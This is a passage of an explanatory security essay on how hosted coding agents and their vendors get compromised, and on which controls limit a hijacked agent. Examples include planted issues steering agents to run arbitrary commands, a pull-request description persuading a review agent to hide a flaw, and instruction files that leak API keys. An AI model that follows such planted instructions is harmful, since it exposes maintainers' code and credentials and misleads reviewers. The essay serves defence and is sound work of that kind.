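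In September he found that the settings file could also make the service load and run a program. He got his program onto the server through a feature that briefly copies a customer's documentation there. The attack depended on timing and worked on the second try. The program sent back the environment variables, which still included the same administrator key because Qodo hadn't replaced it.

Qodo said the key belonged to a development environment that held no customer data. Amiet replied with a list of the servers and stored secrets he could see with the key, some with "prod" in their names. Qodo said these were misnamed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but it is strange to find a development key with administrator rights on a production server. The second flaw matters more because it let Amiet run code on the machine that handled customers' repositories. He concludes that an attacker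 could have read and changed those repositories without the cloud key, though he doesn't report doing this himself. Qodo had fixed all the flaws by October 2025, and this time it replaced the key.

Qodo also has an open-source version that projects can run on their own CI runners. In 2024 Amiet showed that a comment on a pull request could make this version leak its GitHub token, which by default had write access to the code. The flaw was serious, but each stolen token gave access to only one project, so an attacker would have had to repeat the theft for every target. A break-in at Qodo's hosted service could have exposed every customer at once.

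### The servers behind IBM's first test

Amiet got in through conventional tools and settings, while the IBM testers got into a vendor's servers through the agent itself, using a planted issue. The agent could run only commands on an approved list. Its developers had built the list from commands the agent often used in benchmark tests, minus those they considered dangerous. Some of the approved commands had lesser-known features that could start other programs, so text in an issue could lead the agent to run almost anything.

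The testers reached the stored copies of other customers' repositories in this way. The test ran in a separate copy of the service, so no real customer was at risk. Eykholt and colleagues had seen the assistant's source code, which made their work faster, but they think a determined outsider could have worked out the same things.

The developers had relied on their company's existing cloud security, which had protected other applications well enough. Its monitoring didn't flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address. Vendors may therefore detect this kind of intrusion later than they expect.

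A second IBM test, of a platform on which customers build their own chatbots, found that files left by one session were still there when later containers started. One user could therefore have read another's data.

### Amazon Q: the vendor's own release

An attacker can also reach a vendor's customers by altering the agent those customers install. This happened in July 2025 to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant made by Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub token with more access than it needed. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's open-source repository, and an automatic release delivered the code to users in version 1.84.0.

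In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) explains how a stranger could get such a token. CodeBuild, the company's build service, could automatically build pull requests from anyone. The build ran the stranger's code on a machine that had the repository's token in memory, and the code could copy the token. The attacker also took the token for another AWS repository, a toolkit for Microsoft .NET programmers. As with CodeRabbit, the attack did not require manipulating a model.

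AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. Wiz's *CodeBreach* reports that the code did run on users' machines, but a typo kept it from doing what the attacker wanted. In both accounts, customers escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake, not because a safeguard worked. AWS revoked the token, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to remove the old version.

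In January 2026, AWS disclosed a similar weakness. Wiz's researchers had found that four more AWS repositories, including the one for its JavaScript toolkit, had a faulty filter on who could start a build, which let an outsider gain administrator rights over them. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) says the company corrected the filters within 48 hours and found no sign in its logs that anyone besides the researchers had exploited the flaw.

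The Amazon Q attacker didn't hold any customer's GitHub token. The altered extension would have had to find credentials on each developer's machine, which is slower than using an app's key but can still work. The theft of GitHub's internal repositories in May 2026 began with a malicious extension on one employee's device. It also affected customers, at least indirectly. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) told customers who run Enterprise Server to act immediately because of a signing key change.

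### The arithmetic of a shared key

Suppose that breaking in costs an attacker c and that access to one repository is worth v. If each of N repositories has its own key, every break-in costs c and returns v. The attacker gets v/c for each dollar spent, and attacking all N doesn't improve this, because the cost rises as fast as the reward:

Nv / Nc = v/c

If one key opens all N repositories, the attacker pays c once and the return is Nv/c, which is N times as high.

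Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in costs $5,000 and the average repository is worth $10 to an attacker. Attacking repositories one at a time would return a fifth of a cent per dollar spent, but a break-in that yielded a vendor's key to 80,000 of them would return $160 per dollar. A project too small to be worth attacking directly can therefore be at risk through its vendor.

The simple model assumes that a vendor is as easy to break into as a small project, and that the attacker can use the access to every repository before anyone reacts. Both assumptions favour the attacker. If the vendor is k times as hard to break into and the attacker reaches only n repositories before losing access, the return is nv/kc:

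| Assumption | Return per dollar |
|---|---|
| Separate keys | $0.002 |
| One shared key, all 80,000 repositories reached | $160 |
| The same, but the vendor is 20 times as hard to break into | $8 |
| The same, and the attacker reaches only 3,000 repositories | $0.30 |

The attacker loses money in the last row, although the return is still 150 times what separate keys would give. A shared key is the better investment whenever n is larger than k.

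Vendors can usually afford stronger defences than a three-person project can, but they also have to accept files from anyone who signs up, which a small project's own machine may never do. A trial customer could obtain CodeRabbit's key with two prepared files. Amiet's attack mainly required skill, which other attackers also have.

### Limits on using the key

GitHub limits how many requests an app can make. Amiet avoided listing all of CodeRabbit's installations because the thousands of requests required might have used up the app's allowance, which could have interrupted the service and drawn attention. The limit slows an attacker who wants every repository but hardly affects one who wants only the invoicing library, since finding its installation takes a single request.

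An attacker who changes code in many places also has more chances to get caught. If each altered repository independently has a 1% chance of someone noticing and warning the vendor that day, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^n:

| Repositories altered | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |

One warning can end the attack, because the vendor will replace the key. An attacker therefore has reason to change only a few valuable repositories. Copying private code is harder to notice than changing it, so an attacker could do more of it before being detected.

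The model also gives every repository the same value, but a few are worth far more than the rest. If the invoicing library is worth $200,000 to an attacker, it alone would justify the $100,000 break-in at the well-defended vendor. But attacking the library directly would cost only $5,000 on the same figures, so the attacker would go to the vendor first only if the library were better protected than most. Branch rules also reduce the value of a stolen key, although they don't stop an attacker from using it to publish a release.

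A theft in April 2022 fits this picture of selective attackers. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) reports that an attacker used stolen access tokens, which GitHub had issued to two outside services, Heroku and Travis CI, to download data from dozens of organisations, including npm. According to Tech Newsday's *Attackers Use Stolen OAuth App Token To Breach Dozens Of Organizations* (2022), the attacker first listed the organisations each user belonged to, then chose targets and copied some of their private repositories. These were tokens for individual users, not an app's private key, and the attacker is known to have copied code rather than changed it. Heroku hosts applications and Travis CI runs builds, so vendors held access to many customers' repositories before coding agents existed. A hosted agent carries the same risk and also runs strangers' code or reads their text as part of its normal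 work.

Sharing a key doesn't by itself increase the expected number of exposed repositories. If each of 80,000 projects had a 1% chance of losing its own key in a year, about 800 would lose one. If a single vendor had a 1% chance of losing a key shared by all of them, the average would still be 800 a year, but all 80,000 would be exposed together, on average once every 100 years. The average rises if the shared key's wider access attracts more attackers than the vendor's better defences keep out. It falls if the vendor responds quickly. CodeRabbit replaced its key for every customer within three hours of a report, which 80,000 separate owners could not have done.

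## Which controls limit a hijacked agent, and what they cost

The invoicing library's maintainers can't replace their vendor's key, but they can influence most of the steps between a stranger's issue and a release. Nothing makes a model reliably ignore planted text, so it is safest to assume the agent will sometimes follow it. A control is therefore worth having if it blocks a later step in the attack without blocking too much useful work.

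### Nine attacks on eight setups

Isbarov and colleagues measured this trade-off for agents that review pull requests. They used the nine of their eleven attacks that arrive through a pull request. They also gave the agents five honest tasks, such as spotting a vulnerable change or noticing out-of-date documentation. They ran every attack and task five times under each setup:

| Setup | Attacks that still worked | Honest tasks that still worked |
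|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Repository token not stored on the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Outsiders' pull requests refused | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token not stored, fewer tools and Markdown removed | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
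| The same three, and outsiders refused | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Keeping the job's token off the disk is the easiest of these controls to recommend. GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository stores the token beside the code unless the project sets `persist-credentials` to false. Changing that one line stopped three credential thefts and broke none of the legitimate tasks. The change doesn't protect the Gemini API key, which the agent's program holds.

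Removing shell access stopped all the credential thefts in the test, but one legitimate task needed the shell. The restriction would be more disruptive for an agent that fixes bugs, since it usually has to run the code's tests.

Two attacks worked against the three-part setup, but refusing outsiders stopped both. In one, the attacker used a pull-request description to persuade the reviewing agent not to report a flaw. In the other, the attacker submitted a very long pull request to run up the owner's bill.

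All nine attacks came from outsiders, so refusing outsiders stopped every one. It kept four tasks working, so on these figures it looks better alone than in combination. But the filter would not protect against a harmful instruction file that someone had already merged, or against a trusted contributor's stolen account. It also denies outsiders the service, which is a serious drawback for an open-source project that depends on their contributions. Isbarov and colleagues therefore recommend the three-part setup for projects that want automatic reviews of outside work.

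The test is so small that one task separates four of five from three of five. "Two of nine" counts kinds of attack, so it doesn't mean that an attack has a 22% chance of success.

### Why advisory-only permissions left the reviews corrupted

An advisory agent can comment on a pull request but can't merge it. This limit stopped automatic merging, yet all nine attacks still achieved their original aims.

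Four of the attacks aimed to make the agent leave a flaw out of its review. The planted text influences the agent as it writes the review, before any merge, so removing its permission to merge doesn't prevent these attacks. The thefts still worked because an advisory agent has to post comments, and a comment can contain a credential. The attack that increases the owner's bill only requires the agent to run.

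Limiting an agent to advice is still useful. In Li and colleagues' web-server demonstration, a corrupted review led straight to a merge. An advisory agent would have left that decision to a person, although that person would have started with a review that found no vulnerabilities. Nakibly and Babo advise against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate, since an attacker can influence the verdict. That advice should probably also cover a maintainer who merges whatever the agent approves.

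### Who starts the agent, and whose text it reads

A project can allow only people with write access to start the agent. This prevents bulk attacks, because a stranger can no longer trigger a run by opening an issue. But the agent still receives a stranger's text whenever a maintainer starts it by labeling the stranger's issue.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a separate filter in GitHub's Agentic Workflows that decides what text the agent can see, based on the author's relationship to the repository and any vetting the issue or comment has had. The filter doesn't look for suspicious wording, an approach GitHub Next calls a cat-and-mouse game because attackers learn to rephrase. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that these workflows ignore pull requests from forks by default.

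Strangers write many of the useful bug reports, and the agent can't work on any that the filter hides. A maintainer could instead describe the bug to the agent in her own words. This keeps the planted paragraph out of the agent's input, although a false bug report could still mislead her. Describing each issue takes a few minutes, which for a three-person project may be most of the time the agent was meant to save.

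Requiring approval before each run has a similar limit. Isbarov and colleagues note that withholding approval stops every attack, but an approved run is as exposed as it would be without the requirement, because approval neither removes malicious content from the contribution nor restricts what the agent can do.

### Guidance from the trusted branch only

A harness can load instruction files from the default branch and ignore any versions in the pull request. A stranger can still propose a change to those files, but the agent won't follow it until someone merges it.

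Removing Markdown files, as in the GitInject test, is a cruder version of the same idea. It hides legitimate documentation and misses other formats. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's workflow supports tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these as attack routes. They point out that the vendor decides which files an agent treats as instructions and keeps adding to the list, so a project that writes its own blocklist will probably fall behind. Vendors are better placed to provide this control.

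Even a file from the trusted branch can change after the agent starts. In NVIDIA's test, the malicious dependency wrote a new AGENTS.md during the build. NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions, protecting the instruction file and watching for unexpected changes to it.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes one way to protect such files. Its installer hashes each one and stops if the hash differs from the recorded value. The tool also keeps a stamped list of what it installed, but by default it keeps the stamp's key on the same machine. A malicious program under the same user account could read the key and forge the stamp, so the stamp mostly catches accidental changes. A record that the agent's machine can't change would give stronger protection than the stamped list.

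### Removing text that people can't see

GitHub removes hidden comments before its Copilot cloud agent reads an issue or comment. In Nakibly and Babo's replays, this kind of filter stopped the few attacks that had worked.

But a filter that removes only comments can miss instructions hidden elsewhere. The IBM testers hid theirs in a link with no visible text, which appeared on the page as blank space. An attacker can also write the request in visible text.

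Filtering out all hidden text also disrupts projects that use it to coordinate their own agents. Such projects were the source of two-thirds of the hidden text in the census. Nakibly and Babo suggest removing what outsiders write and keeping what the project's members and bots write. They also recommend that any program that acts on an approval marker check who posted it.

Other defences mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, notes that defences that stop a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers adapt to them.

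### Keeping the reader away from the write token

If the agent that reads strangers' text has no write token, it can't leak one. GitHub's Agentic Workflows handle a change in stages:

1. The agent reads the issue and the code with read-only permission. It prepares a patch and a list of the actions it wants, such as opening a pull request.
2. A separate job scans the output and the patch for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.
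3. Only then does a further step make the change, and only if the project declared that kind of action in advance.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "don't trust agents with secrets" among the principles behind this design. The extra work is mainly in setup, since someone has to list every action the agent may request.

The separation is strongest when little can pass between the stages. If an agent can only choose one of eight labels for an issue, the worst a planted instruction can do is produce a wrong label. But a bug-fixing agent has to hand over a patch, which can contain almost anything. The second job may catch an obvious backdoor, but the scanners in Trad and colleagues' tests missed most of the planted flaws.

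The project also loses much of the benefit if the second stage is another agent that trusts the first one's text. Novee Security's attack on OpenAI's repository used this kind of handoff. It is safer for the second stage to be ordinary software that checks for a fixed format.

### One repository and one task

A thief can do less with a narrowly scoped token. An app can request less access than the customer granted, so a vendor can give each task its own token for a single repository with little inconvenience.

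GitHub's permissions aren't always narrow enough, because "Contents" covers both pushing a branch and publishing a release. For its own cloud agent, GitHub uses ordinary software to enforce a tighter limit. The agent can't run Git commands such as a push directly, but it can ask for a simple push to one branch.

Read access needs limits too. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, in which a public issue steered a GitHub Agentic Workflow that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* attributes the danger to combining untrusted input, access across repositories and the ability to post publicly. Staging the writes didn't help because the project had allowed the comment. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the workflow from reading the private ones.

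### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts which files and programs the agent can use, and a firewall restricts where it can send data. In the GitInject tests, the runner's sandbox hid some credentials from shell commands and blocked traffic to outside servers. But Codex's sandbox let the agent read the folder where the download step had stored the repository token. A firewall also doesn't stop the agent from posting the token on GitHub.

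Lists of permitted commands offer less protection than they appear to. The IBM assistant checked each command against approved patterns and skipped its list of banned commands once it found a match. An attacker could therefore get a banned command past the check by attaching it to an approved one.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) presents a stricter system, called ZTAC, for coding agents that an attacker already controls. Such an agent can create a harmless-looking file name that leads to a sensitive file. ZTAC therefore finds the real file behind each name before deciding whether to allow access, and it applies the same rules to every program the agent starts. It contained 72 of 74 attacks and all ten replayed real incidents. Each request took an extra 4.0 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, but three of the seven ordinary workflows stopped working, and many developers would switch off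 a sandbox for that reason. Those three workflows needed to start processes, create a separate Python environment or use a common Git shortcut for saving changes.

### Tracking where the data came from

Other designs let the agent read untrusted text but restrict what it can do afterwards. One such design, information-flow control, labels data and carries the labels along as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

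Each piece of data gets one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may see it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the more restrictive label. With T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for combining, the rule is

T ⊔ U = U.

Before each important tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. A policy might let the agent send a message only if it decided to do so based on trusted data alone.

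Under this rule alone, the agent would lose most of its tools as soon as it read one email from a stranger. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. To get information about the text, it can query a second, isolated model that has no tools. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, so an attacker controls at most one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction.

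CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses a similar separation. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes it as separating privileged planning from quarantined data processing and restricting which data can go into each tool's inputs. The plan comes from the user's request, so an instruction planted in an email can't add a step to it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on simulated office tasks using GPT-4o. They count 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. The cost shows in the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

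| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average of the four falls from about 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. An ordinary agent with the same checks averages about 42%. A stronger model reduces the drop. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. These models are old, so the drop may be smaller today. The extra questions to the isolated model also take time and tokens.

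*A2M* (2026) separately tested rules modelled on FIDES and found less complete protection. It applied them to an agent using GLM-4.6 and attacked the agent through connected tools. Three kinds of attack still succeeded between 11.1% and 22.9% of the time. The test covered only one model and one version of the rules, so it doesn't contradict the original result, but the protection depends on how the policy is written.

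### Why this is harder for coding work

These designs work poorly for coding because the untrusted text often defines the task. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A maintainer who asks an agent to fix the bug described in a stranger's issue is making much the same request.

A policy could let the agent use the issue only to write a patch. That would stop it from publishing a release or searching for credentials, but it wouldn't make the patch safe. When Costa and colleagues counted successful injections, they left out attacks that only altered text without changing which tools the agent called or leaking secrets. This is reasonable for an email assistant, but in a coding agent the altered text may be the payment code.

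Labels also spread quickly through a repository. If one line in a file came from a stranger, a simple system marks the whole file as untrusted, and then every file the agent writes after reading it. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) calls this "taint explosion" and reports that labelling whole configuration files blocked legitimate actions 10.0% of the time. Its own system labels individual settings instead. That suits configuration files, but it is harder to tell which parts of a program a stranger's bug report has influenced.

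The label must also stay with the text through every handoff. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) examines planted text that passes through a trusted intermediary. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the text inherited the intermediary's trust level, and never when it kept its untrusted label. The paper leaves building a way to track labels across handoffs to future work. In a software project, a merge is such a handoff, because a stranger's text becomes part of the trusted code once a maintainer accepts it.

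### What the vendors provide

The four vendors provide different protections by default. The last three entries in the list describe the published GitHub workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested in 2026, which may have changed since.

- **GitHub's Copilot cloud agent** works in a temporary environment behind a firewall. Besides the limits on who starts it and where it can push, GitHub scans its code for security flaws and secrets, checks new dependencies against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, and has a second agent review the result. The agent's commits are signed and link to a log of the session. For automations, the owner chooses which tools the agent can use.
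- **Anthropic's workflow** lets only people with write access start it by default. Its example for reviewing pull requests restricts the agent to reading the pull request and commenting on it, but leaves the repository token on disk. Its example for sorting issues lets anyone start the agent and doesn't restrict its tools.
- **OpenAI's workflow** runs Codex in its standard sandbox. The review example downloads the code as it would look after the merge and also leaves the token on disk.
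- **Google's workflow** doesn't store the repository token and allows the agent only five simple text commands. Google warns against the trigger that makes secrets available to pull requests from forks. With that trigger, an instruction file still got the agent to reveal its Gemini key.

GitHub's agent has the most layers of protection of the four, and only GitHub has the advantage of controlling both the agent and the permission system. The other three leave more decisions to the customer. A project that copies a published example should check who can start the agent, which credentials are on the runner and what the agent can run.

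### The dispute over human approval

Most of these designs rely on a person as the last check. GitHub, for example, requires a person to review and merge its cloud agent's pull requests. There is a good case for this, because a reviewer knows what the project is supposed to do and can ask why a rounding fix needs a new package. In AISI's hacking exercise, only the maintainer's refusal of the agent's pull request kept malicious code out of a real project.

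Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval is "not a reliable security boundary". They were criticising approval at the start of a run, where hidden text can deceive the person who tags the issue. People approve several different things, though, and see something different each time:

| What a person approves | What they see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | The formatted issue | Hidden text, and the files the agent will load |
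| Running a command | The agent's account of it | What the command really does |
| Merging a change | The changed lines and a summary | What a new package contains |
| Publishing a release | A version number and release notes | Changes in other files that the release job reads |

Requiring approval for commands may be the weakest of these controls. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) reviews research on approval prompts in which the agent writes the description of its next action. In other cases, the prompt showed one file while a link redirected the change to another. Some attacks avoided the prompt. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes flaws, since fixed, that could have leaked a developer's GitHub token or run code without confirmation.

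Agents can also produce more changes than people have time to review. If an agent opens 30 pull requests a week and each takes 20 minutes to read properly, reviewing them takes ten hours, which few volunteer maintainers have. Gumbley and Ryan warn of "approval fatigue", in which developers start to trust an agent's output without checking it. They still want a person in the loop, and they think the risk rises dramatically when developers accept changes automatically.

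By default, GitHub doesn't run a project's workflows on its cloud agent's pull request until someone with write access approves them. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, a post on Adnan Khan's site, criticises GitHub for relying on this approval alone, because the workflows then run with privileged access. GitHub's automatic dependency updater, by contrast, gets a separate set of secrets. A reviewer naturally wants to know whether the tests pass before she reads the code, so she may approve the run first and expose the workflows' secrets to code that nobody has read.

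The vendors' case for approval is stronger for merging than for other steps, because the reviewer sees the actual change and can take her time. Approval to start a run or execute a command protects much less. A project would do better to ask for fewer approvals and make each one more careful, for example by requiring close review of changes to dependencies, build scripts and security checks.

### Signed records of what built a release

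A signed build record is a statement from the build system identifying the commit and workflow that produced a package. It includes the package's hash, so a client firm's software can check that it received that exact package.

These records are most useful against a stolen publishing credential. A thief can upload a package from another computer but can't easily produce a record showing that the project's own workflow built it. If the client firms' software rejected packages without such a record, an attack like the one on Cline would probably fail. The same software could reject a release built from an unmerged side branch. Producing the records takes the maintainers modest effort, but they gain little unless the firms check them.

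The record doesn't indicate whether the code is safe. If a reviewer merges a hijacked agent's harmful change, the record will correctly show that the package came from the default branch. A record signed by the compromised build system wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds attack either, because the intruders swapped a file during the build and the record would still have listed the genuine commit.

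Release approval has a related gap, because a maintainer may approve a release file that hasn't changed even though another file it reads has. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* proposes tying the approval to the contents of every repository file the release is set up to read, so that a change to any of them requires a new approval.

### The invoicing library with the controls in place

The library uses a hosted agent, so its maintainers can set only some of these controls themselves. They depend on the vendor for the rest:

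| Control | Who sets it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only maintainers can start the agent | Maintainers | They label a stranger's convincing report |
| Hidden text removed from issues | Vendor | The request is in plain sight |
| Guidance loaded from the default branch | Vendor | Someone has already merged a harmful file |
| Agent has no write token; separate software opens the pull request | Vendor | The patch itself is harmful |
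| Access to this repository only | Both | An attacker steals the vendor's key |
| Sandbox with no other secrets | Vendor | The agent leaks what it can still read |
| Review by a maintainer who didn't label the issue | Maintainers | The reviewer misses the flaw |
| Packages built only from the default branch, with a signed record | Maintainers | The flaw is in the default branch |

With the earlier invented figures, an attacker who can steal a useful credential has a 64% chance of success in 20 attempts. If the agent has no such credential, the attacker has to get a change past the reviewer, and the chance falls to about 10%. If a second reviewer catches half of the harmful changes that the first one misses, the chance falls to about 5%, but a second maintainer has to spend time on every pull request.

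The attack most likely to get through looks like an ordinary request, such as a complaint about rejected account numbers that leads the agent to loosen the check on bank details too much. Nothing is hidden, no credential leaks, the tests pass, and the build record is accurate, so only a reviewer who notices that the new check accepts too much can stop it. The maintainers could make the problem easier to notice by writing tests for what the check must reject and requiring separate approval for any change to those tests.

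The vendor's key is the other large risk, because many of the table's controls don't apply to a thief who has it. The thief could still publish a GitHub release, but the maintainers can limit the damage by keeping new releases from triggering the job that publishes their package.
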